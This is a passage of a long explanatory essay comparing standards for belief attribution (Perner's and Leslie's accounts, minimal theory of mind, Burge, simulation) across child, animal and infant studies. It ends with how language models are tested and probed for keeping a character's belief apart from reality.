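Perner, Baker and Hutton (1994) proposed that three-year-olds have a single concept, "prelief", that covers what adults separate into pretence and belief. A child who thinks in terms of prelief can link Anna with a blue cup, but doesn't distinguish Anna being wrong about the cup from her playing a game with it. In *The many faces of belief* (1995), Perner argued that young children have this limitation because they don't distinguish the state of affairs a belief is about (its reference) from how the believer thinks of it (its presentation).

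Lillard (2001), in *Pretend Play as Twin Earth*, describes the experiment behind the proposal. Children watched a doll put a carrot into an empty cage. In one version the doll had seen a rabbit there, and in the other she knew there was no rabbit. The experimenters asked the children whether the doll really thought there was a rabbit inside or was just pretending. Four-year-olds gave different answers for the two versions, as adults would. Three-year-olds said she was just pretending in both.

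We would expect this if three-year-olds had only prelief, but it has other explanations. Lillard suggests that they may count any action that doesn't fit the facts as pretence, and that they stop counting the mistaken doll as pretending when they come to understand false belief. This is close to Perner's proposal, but the two differ on whether the early notion has anything to do with minds. Perner and his colleagues thought that a child who relates someone to a situation that doesn't exist must understand the relation as mental. Lillard cites the psychologist Paul Harris's different suggestion that children may take a pretend situation to exist "elsewhere", as the events of a story do, without placing it in anybody's mind.

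Leslie's account of three-year-olds' errors also fits the results. A child who has the concept of belief but assumes by default that beliefs are true will reject the answer that the doll really thinks there is a rabbit, which leaves only "just pretending". The experiment therefore shows that three-year-olds don't sort these cases as adults do, but it can't show that they have one notion instead of two. It would help to ask how the doll will react when she looks into the cage, since only the mistaken doll should be surprised.

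Lillard also reviews an experiment in which three-year-olds did surprisingly well. Hickling, Wellman and Gottfried (1997) had a puppet pretend that a glass contained chocolate milk. After the puppet left, the child and the experimenter pretended that the glass was empty. When the puppet came back, 78% of three-year-olds said it thought there was chocolate milk in the glass. They did equally well in a second experiment, where the new pretence was about another drink, such as orange juice, so they couldn't succeed by choosing whatever wasn't real.

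Three-year-olds can evidently keep track of one character's pretence after moving on to another, but this doesn't rule out prelief. A child who doesn't distinguish thinking from pretending could still say that the puppet "thinks" there is milk in the glass. The children also didn't have to ignore a real drink, which probably made the task easier than a standard false-belief task.

### What changes at four

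Perner and his colleagues expected children who understand mental representation in one setting to apply that understanding in others. If so, children who pass false-belief tasks should soon realise that pretending also depends on what is in the pretender's mind. Lillard tested this with a troll called Moe, who is hopping like a kangaroo but has never seen one and doesn't know that they hop. Moe therefore can't be pretending to be a kangaroo. Yet across 23 experiments, four-year-olds gave the right answer only 26% of the time on average. Five-year-olds averaged 46% across 11 experiments. Where the researchers also gave these children a false-belief task, the children passed it at the normal rate for their age.

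Some critics suggested that the children called Moe's hopping pretence because they had no other explanation for it. Lillard therefore told four-year-olds that a character was hopping because the pavement was hot. They usually repeated this reason correctly, but on 87% of trials they still said he was pretending to be a rabbit. Younger children do better on tasks in which the pretender's actions agree with his thoughts, so the conflict between Moe's actions and his thoughts may hide some of what they know. Even so, the results pose a problem for the idea that children gain a general understanding of mental representation at four.

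Leslie's account is easier to reconcile with the Moe results, because he never claimed that a child with the concept of pretending knows what pretending involves. For the same reason, the results do little to support his account.

One of Perner's own experiments raises doubts about how well children understand false belief even when they pass the test. In the story, John puts some chocolates on the top shelf and goes out, and someone moves them to the bottom shelf. Perner and a colleague asked thirty children, aged from four years eight months to five years five months, what John would say if someone asked him where the chocolates were, and 70% correctly said "on the top shelf". They also asked how John would answer "Do you know where the chocolates are?", and only 33% correctly said he would answer yes. Thirteen children got only the first question right, and two got only the second right.

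Perner used these results to argue that children don't solve such problems by imagining themselves as John, because then both questions should be about equally easy. The results also bear on his own standard, because people who hold a false belief take it to be true, so a child who fully understood John's mistake would expect him to say that he knew. Harris had objected that children in an earlier version of the experiment might have misheard the question as being about whether John *really* knows. The later version offered the two possible replies on picture cards, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

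Fabricius and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptual Access Reasoning (PAR) in Developing a Representational Theory of Mind*, argue that young children pass false-belief tasks without understanding that beliefs can misrepresent. If they are right, the usual false-belief task does not test whether a child meets Perner's standard, although Perner relied on it. A judge who adopts the standard should at least ask further questions, such as whether Anna would say she knows the colour of the cup and what would make her change her mind.

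### Leslie's reply: the concept comes before the theory

*How to acquire a 'representational theory of mind'* (Leslie, 2000), the fullest reply to Perner, traced their disagreement to an assumption about concepts. Perner held that a mental concept gets its meaning from its place in a theory. On this view, a child has the concept of belief only if she has a theory that beliefs are representations. Without that theory, her concept would refer to something else.

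In 1991 Perner thought of a representation as a medium, such as a picture itself rather than the scene it shows. Leslie thought a child would naturally apply this to minds by supposing that Maxi carries a mental picture of the chocolate in the blue box and consults it when he returns. Leslie found this idea attractive because four-year-olds could have such a thought, and because adults can point to pictures and discuss them in a way that they can't with beliefs. But experiments with out-of-date photographs were evidence against it, and by 1995 Perner had replaced the general theory of representation with a theory of mental representation.

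On the revised theory, a child who understands Anna's mistake represents her as "semantically evaluating" a mental representation that expresses the proposition that the cup is blue. To evaluate something semantically is to assess whether it is true. Leslie raised several objections:

- **Evidence.** The general theory could draw support from children's understanding of pictures and models. The only evidence for the new one is that children pass false-belief tasks, which is what it was supposed to explain.
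- **Difficulty.** To hold the theory, a child needs the concepts *semantic*, *evaluate*, *mental*, *representation*, *express* and *proposition*. It is at least as hard to explain how she acquires any of these as how she acquires the concept of belief.
- **Specificity.** Anna could also hope or pretend that the cup is blue, and the theory would describe these states in the same way. It would even fit prelief. Adding that she evaluates the representation *in the way that believers do* would make the theory circular.

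Leslie adds, crediting the philosopher Jerry Fodor, that evaluating a representation as true is not the same as believing what it expresses. His example is a copy of Einstein's paper on special relativity. Leslie hasn't read it, but he takes what it says to be true because he trusts physicists. He still doesn't believe its propositions in the ordinary sense, because he doesn't know what they are.

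Leslie suggested instead that a concept can connect with things in the world without a theory. An infant can have the concept of red because her visual system responds to red things, without knowing what redness is. Perhaps some mechanism in the mind connects the concept of belief with beliefs in a similar way. What the child later learns about beliefs would change her *conception* of them (what she knows about them) but not which states her *concept* refers to.

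If so, children use the concept of belief to come to understand misrepresentation. A child sees a dog chase a squirrel, which runs up one tree while the dog barks at another. She can explain this by saying that the dog thinks the squirrel is in the second tree. As she notices more such cases, she builds an everyday theory of how people and animals get things wrong.

### How much of each argument survives

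Leslie's objections are persuasive against Perner's explanation of how children acquire the concept of belief, but they are less damaging to Perner's standard. A judge can ask whether a system understands that beliefs can be wrong without assuming that it acquired the concept of belief through this understanding. The system also does not need the six concepts Leslie lists to meet the standard. People who say "Anna is wrong about the cup" understand that she has misrepresented it, though few of them could explain what a proposition is.

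Doherty and Perner later put the requirement more simply in *Mental files* (2020), by distinguishing between relating a person to objects or facts and relating her to a proposition that she can evaluate as true or false. Two-year-olds can already relate people to objects or facts to some extent. For example, when they need a parent's help to get a toy, they adjust what they tell the parent according to whether the parent saw where it went. But a child who only keeps track of which facts a person has encountered can represent the person as ignorant but not as mistaken.

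A small experiment by Counihan and a colleague shows the difference. They played hide-and-seek with eleven Dutch children aged from just under three to four. While the teacher was out of the room, each child hid in a play tent with one of the experimenters. All but one correctly said that the teacher hadn't seen them hide. When the experimenter asked where the teacher thought they were, almost all answered "here" or "in the tent". The children knew what she had missed but did not credit her with a false belief. Counihan acknowledges that they may have been answering a simpler question, such as where they were.

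Stated in this simpler way, Perner's standard is close to Leslie's. An M-representation ties the content "it is blue" to the real cup, so it already contains both what Anna's belief is about and how the belief presents it. It need not contain a judgement that the belief is right or wrong. In 1994 Leslie wrote that young children handle believing and pretending explicitly but truth and reference only implicitly. On this view, a child has a concept of believing, and the way her mind processes contents keeps false beliefs from causing trouble, but she doesn't have to think about truth. The main remaining difference is that Perner requires her to represent the belief as true or false *of the cup*.

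Leslie sometimes read Perner as also requiring children to distinguish mental states by their form, as psychologists do when they distinguish a mental image of a cat on a mat from a mental sentence about it. Perner's discussion of the medium suggested this reading. Leslie was right that false-belief tasks provide no evidence of this ability, since whether a belief is false depends on its content. But a system can understand that Anna is mistaken without knowing whether her belief is more like a picture or a sentence, so a judge need not include this ability in the standard.

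On Leslie's view, having the concept of belief depends on a mechanism that responds to beliefs, so a judge has to find out what the mechanism responds to. It might respond only to what was last in front of Anna's eyes. Leslie recognised a similar worry about dogs, since a creature might appear to have our concept of a dog when its concept only overlaps with ours. A judge can reduce the doubt by testing whether the system understands other ways of being wrong, for instance that Anna could have looked straight at the cup under a blue lamp and been mistaken about its colour. A judge who prefers Leslie's standard may still want some of the evidence that Perner's requires.

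Part of the dispute is about the word "metarepresentation". Friedman and Leslie reject Perner's restriction on the term. As they use it, a child metarepresents if she represents pretending as *pretending*, whether or not she represents it as a mental representation. Rakoczy (2012), in *Do infants have a theory of mind?*, finds the same problem in research on infants, where the two sides understand the question so differently that they often talk past each other. A report that a system "has metarepresentation" is therefore of little use unless it specifies the standard.

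Leslie's standard is the better starting point for deciding whether a system has beliefs about beliefs at all, because adults can attribute beliefs without having thought about what representation is. Perner's is better if the system has to explain or correct people's mistakes. The table compares the two, using the simpler form of Perner's standard, which doesn't require a theory of the medium.

| | Leslie's standard | Perner's standard |
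|---|---|---|
| What it requires | The system ties a separate content to Anna and to the real cup, and represents her attitude as believing. | The system understands that Anna's belief is about the real cup and can be right or wrong about it. |
| A system that would pass this standard and fail the other | It predicts what Anna will say and do, and distinguishes her believing from her pretending. But it has no idea that a belief can be incorrect, so it can't say whether she has made a mistake. | It understands that Anna has an inaccurate representation of the cup, but not whether she believes, hopes or pretends that it is blue. It passes only if we apply the general requirement about representations and ignore Perner's aim of distinguishing belief from pretence. |
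| What speaks for choosing it | It doesn't demand a theory that ordinary users of the concept may lack, and a judge can test its parts separately. | It excludes systems that only pair a person with an unreal situation, and it covers what is distinctive about a false belief, namely that the believer is wrong about the real world. |

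## Weaker standards and what they would let through

Leslie and Perner both require a system to represent Anna's belief as a belief. A judge can require less, and sometimes has to, since an infant or a bird can't explain why Anna is wrong about the cup. But a lower standard also admits systems that get the right answers in some simpler way. How much this matters depends on how the judge will use the verdict.

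### Behaviour alone

The weakest standard is based only on a system's behavior. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a thing has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He called this the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess program takes this stance when they ask which move the program would want to make, without knowing how its circuits work. By the same reasoning, a system attributes a belief to Anna if we can reliably predict the system's behavior by supposing that it does.

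The best argument for this standard is that we already use it on one another. We conclude that a friend knows what Anna thinks without examining the friend's brain. If a system responded correctly to everything Anna saw, heard and worked out for herself, it would be odd to deny that it attributes beliefs just because it lacked a structure that a psychologist had proposed.

Hedger objects that the intentional stance ignores the difference between things with and without minds, unless Dennett wants to say that thermostats and lightning bolts have minds. A defender can answer that we predict thermostats just as well without mentioning beliefs. But the same reasoning makes it harder to show that a system attributes beliefs, because we may predict the system just as well by supposing that it follows rules about behaviour.

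Povinelli raised this problem about chimpanzees, and Perner extended it to people. Perner's version became pressing in 2005, when Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds looked longer when an actor searched somewhere that didn't fit her false belief. Low and Watts (2013) write in *Attributing False Beliefs About Object Identity Reveals a Signature Blind Spot* that Perner and his colleague Ted Ruffman thought such looks might reflect only a learned rule of this kind.

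Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, take the problem to its extreme by imagining a demon that knows everything people have ever done and every regularity in it. The demon could predict what we will do next without considering our minds at all. They therefore suggest looking for evidence other than correct predictions:

- **Explanations.** The experimenter shows Maxi searching in the wrong place and asks why he did. A child who mentions what Maxi thought is using more than a rule about behaviour. This is less informative about a language model, which has read a great many such explanations.
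- **Interference.** Adults were slower and less accurate at saying how many objects they could see when someone else in the scene saw a different number, although that person was irrelevant to the task. People who had only rules about behaviour would have no reason to work out the other person's view.
- **Learning from oneself.** Scrub-jays hide food, and some steal what others have hidden. In one experiment, birds that had stolen before later moved the food they had hidden in front of an observer and left the food they had hidden in private. Birds that had never stolen did little of this. A rule about what other birds do gives no obvious reason why a bird's own thefts should matter, though stealing might simply have taught the thieves that hidden food disappears.

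An experiment can also test one rule at a time. Hedger thinks many four- and five-year-olds reason that a person who hasn't seen where something is will get it wrong. With two boxes, this rule correctly predicts where Maxi will look for his chocolate, because the only wrong box is the one where he left it. If the experimenter adds a third box that has never held chocolate, the rule fits both wrong boxes, but Maxi still believes the chocolate is where he left it. Hedger reports that four- and five-year-olds fail this version. He also reports that Perner and a colleague found that children passed after some changes to the test, but he doubts this result.

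A test designed to rule out a particular rule is evidence against that rule only. In *Animal Minds*, Halina (2024) finds a similar difficulty across research on animals, where the evidence often fails to decide between rival hypotheses. Anyone who judges by behaviour alone should therefore say which situations the tests covered, because the verdict gives little assurance about others.

### Minimal theory of mind

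Zawidzki (2013), in *Commentary on Butterfill and Apperly*, calls the choice between metarepresentation and mere generalisations about behaviour a false one. Butterfill and Apperly describe something in between, which they compare to avoiding poison by smell. A person with no idea of what a toxin is can keep track of toxicity fairly well by refusing food that smells foul and offering friends only food that doesn't. Butterfill and Apperly ask whether a system could likewise represent something simpler in place of belief, as this person represents odour in place of toxicity.

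They build their answer in four steps. Suppose Anna puts the cup in the cupboard, and Ben moves it to the dishwasher while she is out.

1. **Goals.** The system groups movements by the outcome they serve. Anna's walking, reaching and grasping all serve to get the cup. The goal here is the outcome itself, not an intention in Anna's mind.
2. **Encountering.** Anna's *field* is the set of objects that are close enough, well enough lit and suitably placed in front of her, with nothing opaque in between. She *encounters* whatever is in her field. The system assumes that she can't act on a particular object unless she has encountered it.
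3. **Registration as a condition of success.** Anna *registers* an object at a location if and only if she most recently encountered it there. The registration is correct if the object is there now. The system assumes that she will succeed in getting the cup only if she registers it correctly.
4. **Registration as a cause.** Anna will act as if the object were where she registers it.

When Anna left, the system had REGISTERS(Anna, cup, cupboard). Ben's move doesn't change this, because Anna hasn't encountered the cup since. From the third step, the system predicts that she will fail to get the cup. From the fourth, it predicts that she will look in the cupboard, which is the right answer to a standard false-belief task. Butterfill and Apperly also allow registration to cover properties other than location. The system then needs only REGISTERS(Anna, cup, blue) to answer "blue" when asked what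 colour Anna thinks the cup is.

The behaviour of some animals fits these steps. In a study of chimpanzees competing for food, low-ranking animals went for a hidden piece more often if the dominant animal had not seen where it was. The second step can explain this. They also did so if the dominant had seen the food hidden but had not seen it moved afterwards, and explaining that requires the third step. Butterfill and Apperly claim only that chimpanzees could reason this way, not that they do.

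Registration is a state of Anna's that the system can use to predict anything she does with the cup, whether she means to fetch it, hide it or show it to Ben. It is therefore more than the rule "people search where they last saw a thing", which covers only where she will search. The system can also reason backwards from her actions. If Anna goes straight to the dishwasher and takes out the cup, the system can infer that she has registered the cup there, perhaps because she came back unnoticed.

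Attributing a registration to Anna isn't metarepresentation, because registration relates her to the cup and not to a representation of the cup. A registration can be incorrect, as a belief can, but only in that the cup is no longer where Anna encountered it. A registration also has nothing that corresponds to Leslie's quoted content, and it doesn't distinguish believing that the cup is in the cupboard from supposing or pretending that it is.

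The strongest argument for the idea is that people often quickly track what others see and believe, even when they don't need to, yet reasoning about beliefs seems to take attention and memory. In one study, adults took longer to answer an unexpected question about someone's belief than a matching question about the facts. Butterfill and Apperly suggest that adults have a fast system that tracks registrations and a slower one that represents beliefs, and that infants may have only the fast one.

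### Why registration must fail on identity

Butterfill and Apperly derive a limit from the definition. Suppose the cup is Ben's birthday present, and Anna doesn't know it. Then:

REGISTERS(Anna, cup, cupboard)
the cup = Ben's present
therefore REGISTERS(Anna, Ben's present, cupboard)

The cup is Ben's present, so anyone standing to the left of the cup is standing to the left of Ben's present. The inference about what Anna registers is valid for the same reason. It would be invalid with "believes" in place of "registers", because Anna may not know that the cup is Ben's present. A system that can attribute only registrations therefore can't explain why Anna would keep searching the house for Ben's present when she knows where the cup is.

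The same limit applies when someone takes two things for one. If Ben swaps the cup for another that looks exactly like it, Anna will think she is looking at the old one. But she has encountered the new cup, so a minimal system records a registration of it and cannot record that she takes it for the old one.

Low and Watts tested whether people's quick reactions have this limit. Sixteen three-year-olds, sixteen four-year-olds and twenty adults watched films of a man who always reached for blue toys, or in some versions red ones. In the "blue" films, a toy dog that was red on one side and blue on the other travelled from one box to a second with its blue side towards the man. Inside the second box, in a recess visible only to the viewers, the dog spun round and showed both colours. It then went back to the first box with its red side towards the man. He had reason to think that a blue dog was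 still in the second box, so he should reach for that box, although it was empty.

For comparison, the same people watched a woman answer the telephone while a puppet moved a ball from one box to another. In both films, a beep and a light signalled that the person was about to reach. Low and Watts recorded where the viewers looked first in the next 1.75 seconds, then asked them which box the person would look in.

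| Correct responses | 3-year-olds | 4-year-olds | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| First look, moved ball | 94% | 100% | 90% |
| First look, two-coloured dog | 6% | 6% | 25% |
| Spoken answer, moved ball | 31% | 75% | 100% |
| Spoken answer, two-coloured dog | 13% | 56% | 95% |

The most striking result is that 70% of the adults said the man would reach into the empty box, though they had looked first at the other one. The four-year-olds' spoken answers about the dog are less impressive than Low and Watts suggest, since 56% is nine children out of sixteen, and guessing between two boxes would give about eight.

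Critics reply that the film of the dog is simply harder, because viewers have to mentally rotate the dog to work out what the man saw. Low and Watts point out that adults have mature self-control and still looked at the wrong box. That doesn't fully answer the critics, because an adult may need more than 1.75 seconds to do the rotation. The adults' looks are consistent with a fast system that ignores how things appear to people, but also with a single system that hadn't finished working out what the man saw.

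*Are There Signature Limits in Early Theory of Mind?* (Fizke, Butterfill and colleagues, 2017) studied how toddlers help, using a task that gave them more time. In the first experiment, with 67 children averaging 31 months, a puppet named Susi left her toy in a box. An experimenter moved it to a second box, either behind Susi's back or while she watched. Susi then struggled to open the first box. If she had missed the move, she presumably wanted the toy, and a helpful child might open the second box instead. If she had watched the move, she must have wanted the first box for some other reason. The children's help differed between the two cases (p = .037).

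In the identity version, the toy was a bunny that turned inside out to become a carrot. The experimenter transformed it, with or without Susi watching, and later put the carrot where everyone could see it. Susi then tried to open the empty box, as if the bunny were still inside. Whether she had seen the transformation made no significant difference to how the children helped (p = .166). A second experiment, with younger toddlers and more closely matched tasks, again found a significant difference for location (p = .018) but not for identity (p = .207).

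A non-significant difference is weak evidence that no difference exists. Fizke and colleagues compared the two false-belief conditions directly and found a difference in the first experiment but not in the second. They describe their findings as not particularly strong, and mention that the toddlers may have thought of the toy as a bunny with a carrot hidden inside, which would make the task about location after all.

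In *False belief attribution in toddlers*, Grazzani, Conte and Datteri (2026) used a design that Butterfill and Apperly had themselves proposed. Fifty toddlers aged 20 to 24 months watched a film with a puppet that was a wolf on one side and a granny on the other. After the puppet had gone, an actress reached behind a screen for "the wolf". This made sense if she thought there were two puppets, but should have been surprising if she knew there was one. The toddlers showed no more surprise when she knew there was one than when she thought there were two. Grazzani and colleagues rightly urge "extreme caution", because they gave the toddlers no comparable task about location, so we can't tell whether the film would have revealed any understanding of belief. They also note that other researchers have failed to replicate parts of the earlier work on infants, so even infants' success with location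 is less secure than it once seemed.

The best evidence against the limit comes from *Infants understand deceptive intentions to implant false beliefs about identity* (Scott, Richman and Baillargeon, 2015). In the study, 36 infants aged 17 months watched a woman who played with another woman's rattling toys whenever the owner was out of the room. She ignored the silent toys, which the owner threw away. Then the owner brought in a rattling toy that looked just like one of the discarded silent ones. While the owner was out, the first woman pocketed it and put a silent toy in its place. Infants looked for an average of 19.6 seconds if the substitute was a different colour from the stolen toy, and 11.3 seconds if it looked identical. When the stolen toy was also silent, so that the thief had no clear reason to take it, they looked for about the same time at both substitutions.

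Scott and colleagues conclude that the infants knew the trick could work only if the owner mistook one toy for the other. In two further experiments, infants took into account the owner's habit of shaking her toys, and expected her to be fooled by an identical substitute. If this is right, registrations alone can't explain the results.

But the infants may have needed only to expect an owner to react when a toy looks different or fails to rattle, and to understand that the thief wanted to avoid a reaction. Fizke and colleagues similarly complain that studies of this sort rest on single scenarios that nobody has checked with adults. On the other side, Scott and colleagues criticize defenders of minimal theory of mind for explaining some earlier infant studies by saying that infants track which *type* of object a person takes to be present. A relation to the object itself shouldn't include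 how the object appears, so each extension of this kind makes registration more like belief.

Whether infants have this limit is therefore unsettled, but the derivation doesn't depend on infants. Any system that correctly predicts people's mistakes about identity, in situations too varied for a few learned rules to cover, is attributing more than registration.

### Burge's argument

The philosopher Tyler Burge argued in 2018 that even minimal theory of mind gives infants too much credit. In his view, to represent a state as mental, one must represent it as conscious or as representational, and the experiments don't show that infants or animals do either. He thinks infants explain behaviour by states that carry information, store it and drive action. A slug has states like these, which respond reliably to a nearby lettuce leaf and guide the slug to it, but few people would say that the slug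 perceives the leaf or intends to eat it. Infants' explanations are much richer than this example and allow for stored information that no longer matches the world. Burge denies that this amounts to attributing mental states, and he thinks most of the spoken tasks that four-year-olds pass don't show that children attribute them either.

The philosopher Pierre Jacob replied that young children distinguish someone who is ignorant from someone who is mistaken, even though neither may have had a chance to sense where the object is now. Burge can answer that the mistaken person has stored out-of-date information, while the ignorant person has none.

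A more serious difficulty is that Burge takes his notion of representation from the science of perception, where genuine representation begins with abilities such as seeing a surface as the same colour in different lights. Adults who say that Anna thinks the cup is blue aren't relying on that science. If the question is when children come to understand minds as ordinary adults do, the standard has to be one that ordinary adults meet.

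Burge's own work on perception suggests a further reply. He holds that an animal can perceive an objective world without having the concept of objectivity, because of the way its perceptual system works. Perhaps an infant can likewise treat Anna's state as something that can be right or wrong without having the concept of truth. The infant would do so by updating what she attributes to Anna when Anna sees a change and not updating it when Anna doesn't. But a system that tracks registrations does this too, so anyone who accepts the reply must also accept, as Perner would not, that very simple updating can amount to representing a belief.

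Part of this dispute is about which states should be called "mental", and no experiment will settle that. Burge's argument is still a useful caution when reading the literature, because a finding that infants "attribute false beliefs" may mean only that they keep track of what information people have.

### Simulation

Another way to work out what Anna thinks is to imagine being in her position. Someone can imagine having seen a blue cup and left the room, then ask what colour the cup is, and automatically answer "blue". Defenders of simulation argue that this saves a lot of work. If Anna hears that Ben has been using red paint and finds a splash of it beside the cup, she may suspect that the cup is no longer blue. Someone imagining her position can reach the same suspicion with ordinary common sense, without a theory of how people form beliefs.

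The philosopher Alvin Goldman divided simulating another person's mind into stages. The simulator adopts pretend beliefs and desires, applies their own reasoning to them, and assigns the result to the other person. In his version, the simulator must recognise what kind of state the result is, such as a belief, before assigning it, so metarepresentation is part of the last step.

Robert Gordon tried to explain belief attribution without metarepresentation. In his account, the simulator imagines being Anna, rather than imagining himself in her place and then transferring the result to her. "I" in the imagined situation already refers to Anna, so "What colour does Anna think the cup is?" becomes a question about the cup. François Recanati applied a similar idea to language, which Meini and Voltolini (2009) explain with an example from fiction in *How pretence can really be metarepresentational*.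 "Charlemagne is an imbecile" is true in the world of Luigi Pulci's poem *Morgante* and false of the real emperor, and a reader can follow the poem without thinking about it as a representation. On this approach, to say what Anna believes is to talk about the cup as it is in Anna's world.

The difficulty comes when the simulator stops imagining and has to connect the result, "the cup is blue", with Anna. Adding her name isn't enough, given Perner's objection to Gordon that the same exercise would work for pretence. Recording that *Anna believes* the cup is blue would bring back metarepresentation.

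Gordon could reply that the simulator needs no record. While imagining being Anna, the simulator is ready to say "blue", so he can expect her to say it. This works for a single prediction made on the spot, but not if he wants to tell Ben that Anna is wrong. He then has to consider her view and the real cup together, and inside the simulation she isn't wrong.

Meini and Voltolini propose a less demanding last step for pretence. The pretender has to be aware that one representation doesn't belong in the same model of the world as another, but needs no concept of a representation. They think this brings simulation closer to the theories it opposes. This awareness would let a simulator keep Anna's blue cup apart from the real red one. But the proposal is about pretence, so it doesn't supply anything that marks Anna's state as a belief.

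### Which standard suits which purpose

Behavioural tests are enough for someone who only wants to know whether a system will respond properly to Anna, provided the tests resemble the situations in which the system will be used. A program that reminds people about changes they have missed can be useful if it just keeps a list of who has seen what, and its users don't need to know whether it has the concept of belief.

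Research on infants and animals needs more than this, because the aim is to find out how they succeed. Registration is most useful here as the alternative explanation that evidence for belief attribution has to rule out. If a chimpanzee's choices depend only on where a rival last encountered some food, they are not enough to show that the chimpanzee attributes beliefs.

Simulation is less useful as a standard. It describes how a system might reach the answer "blue", but the judge still has to ask what the system does with that answer.

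None of the three weaker standards is enough for a system that must handle aliases and disguises, tell an honest mistake from a joke, or explain to Anna what she has got wrong. These tasks depend on how Anna thinks of the cup and whether she believes what she says about it, so the judge has to use Leslie's standard or Perner's.

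## Testing whether attributed content is kept apart from reality

Leslie and Perner both require a system to keep Anna's belief that the cup is blue apart from the fact that it is red. A researcher can test this by giving a language model a short text, then asking it what Anna thinks and what is true. If the text is carelessly written, the model can pass just by repeating a word.

### Ruling out copying and recency

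If the text contains only "Anna believes the cup is blue", a model can correctly answer "blue" by repeating any colour it finds. Steele and colleagues measured how much this shortcut helps by asking a small model, with three billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), what one character thinks another believes. The model scored 94% when the text mentioned one colour and 28% when it mentioned two. Guessing between the two colours would give 50%, but the model did worse because it tended to answer with the real colour.

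A fair text therefore needs two colours, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." But if the real colour always comes last, a model that repeats the last colour will always be right about reality, so Steele and colleagues put the clauses in random order. They had the model complete "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is" and "The cup is". The table shows how some simple strategies would score on the first two prompts if each clause order came up half the time.

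| Strategy | "Anna thinks the cup is" | "In fact the cup is" | Effect of clause order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last colour | 50% | 50% | Right in one order, wrong in the other |
| Always give the real colour | 0% | 100% | None |
| Always give the colour Anna believes | 100% | 0% | None |
| Find the clause worded most like the question | 100% | 100% | None |

Asking both questions exposes a model that always gives the colour Anna believes or always gives the real one, and comparing the two orders exposes a model that repeats the last colour mentioned. Neither check catches a model that relies on similar wording, because it can match "Anna thinks" with "Anna believes".

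A story can leave the belief unstated, so that the model has to work it out. In one of Steele and colleagues' stories, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. The model then has to complete "Carol thinks the cup is". No sentence pairs Carol's name with a colour. Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, scored 87% on these stories, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on whether the painter Carol saw went first or last. Another small model, Pythia-2.8B, was about half as accurate when that painter went first as when that painter went last. Three models with about seven billion parameters got the stories right in either order, so they did more than copy. However, a system that only records what Carol last encountered would also pass.

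A judge should also vary the kind of story. Llama-3.1-8B scored 88% on one kind of question about what one character thinks another believes. In stories about an object that someone had moved, it scored 57% to 65%, and its answers depended mostly on which place the text mentioned first.

Worked examples in the prompt can help or mislead. Models that hadn't been trained to follow instructions often repeated the last colour, and four worked examples stopped a seven-billion-parameter model from doing this. Steele and colleagues used different verbs and sentence patterns in the examples than in the test, so that the model couldn't learn a copying rule from them. But the same examples led the three-billion-parameter model to adopt a strategy that depended on clause order.

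It is unreasonable to require perfect scores, because people make mistakes on these tests. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 192 of the moved-object passages by Trott and colleagues. People answered the false-belief questions correctly 83% of the time.

### How a model looks back for a belief

The first studies of models' internals used probes. Prakash and colleagues credit Zhu, Zhang and Wang with showing in 2024 that simple probes can read different characters' beliefs from a model's activations. Zhu and colleagues also altered those activations, which substantially changed the model's performance on theory-of-mind tasks. This was good evidence that the activations contained information about beliefs and that it had some effect on the model's answers, but it did not show how the model gets from the story to the answer.

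Prakash and colleagues traced those steps. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Bob believes the bottle contains. They found that the model answers through what they call lookbacks. While reading, it stores a piece of information together with a label, which they call an address. Later it forms a matching label, a pointer, and uses it to fetch what it stored. In Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, the process runs like this:

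1. **Numbering.** The model marks Bob as the first character, the bottle as the first object and beer as the first drink. Between layers 20 and 34, Bob's and the bottle's numbers are in the activations for their own words.
2. **Binding.** By layers 33 to 38, the activations for the word "beer" also contain copies of Bob's number and the bottle's number. These copies are the address, and they tie Bob, the bottle and the beer together.
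3. **Finding the right drink.** The question mentions Bob and the bottle, so the model copies their numbers to the last token of the prompt. There they act as pointers. They match the address at "beer", and the model fetches beer's number, which amounts to "the first drink".
4. **Fetching the word.** From layer 34 to layer 52, the last token holds only that number. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses the number to look back again and fetch "beer" itself.

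The matching relies on attention, which moves information from one token to another. The model computes a list of numbers *q* (the query) for the current token and a list *k* (the key) for each earlier token. It weights each earlier token in proportion to exp(*q*·*k*/√*d*), where *d* is the length of each list. A pointer and its address produce a *q* and a *k* that point in similar directions, so *q*·*k* is large and most of the attention goes to the right word.

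Prakash and colleagues suggest that a model would learn to do this because it reads a text from beginning to end without knowing what question will follow. It therefore makes sense for the model to label information that might be useful and fetch it only when a question requires it.

An experiment supports the binding step. The researchers ran the same story with its two sentences in the opposite order, then copied the activations for "beer" and "coffee" from that run into the same words in the original run. This changed only the information the model had stored about the drinks' order and owners. When the researchers did this in layers 33 to 38, the model's answer flipped from one drink to the other.

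If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla, the model makes another lookback. It labels the sentence about who can see whom, returns to it while processing the question, and retrieves information about Carla that lets it include her coffee in what Bob believes. Prakash and colleagues think this information is probably Carla's number, but they can't confirm that using stories with only two characters.

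The lookback mechanism meets Leslie's requirement that a system tie a content to a particular agent and a particular thing. It is weaker evidence that the model keeps the content apart from reality, because no character in these stories has a false belief. Each character fills a different container, so Bob either knows what a container holds or doesn't, and if he doesn't, the correct answer is "unknown". The prompt also states that characters form beliefs only about what they do or observe. A system could follow this rule with a list of who has encountered what, much like Butterfill and Apperly's registrations. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears on BigToM, a separate set of stories that includes false beliefs, which makes such a list less likely to be the whole explanation.

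### One slot for the believed and the real colour

Steele and colleagues studied the harder case, in which the believed and real colours conflict. They used a method called distributed alignment search, which looks for a small part of a model's activations that controls its answer. Suppose *a* is the list of activations at one place while the model processes a text about a blue cup, and *a*′ is the corresponding list for a red one. The method learns a matrix *R* that picks out a few directions in the activations, and replaces *a* with

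*a* + *RR*ᵀ(*a*′ − *a*)

This copies the "red" values along those directions and leaves everything else unchanged. When this alone changes the answer to "red", Steele and colleagues call those directions a value slot.

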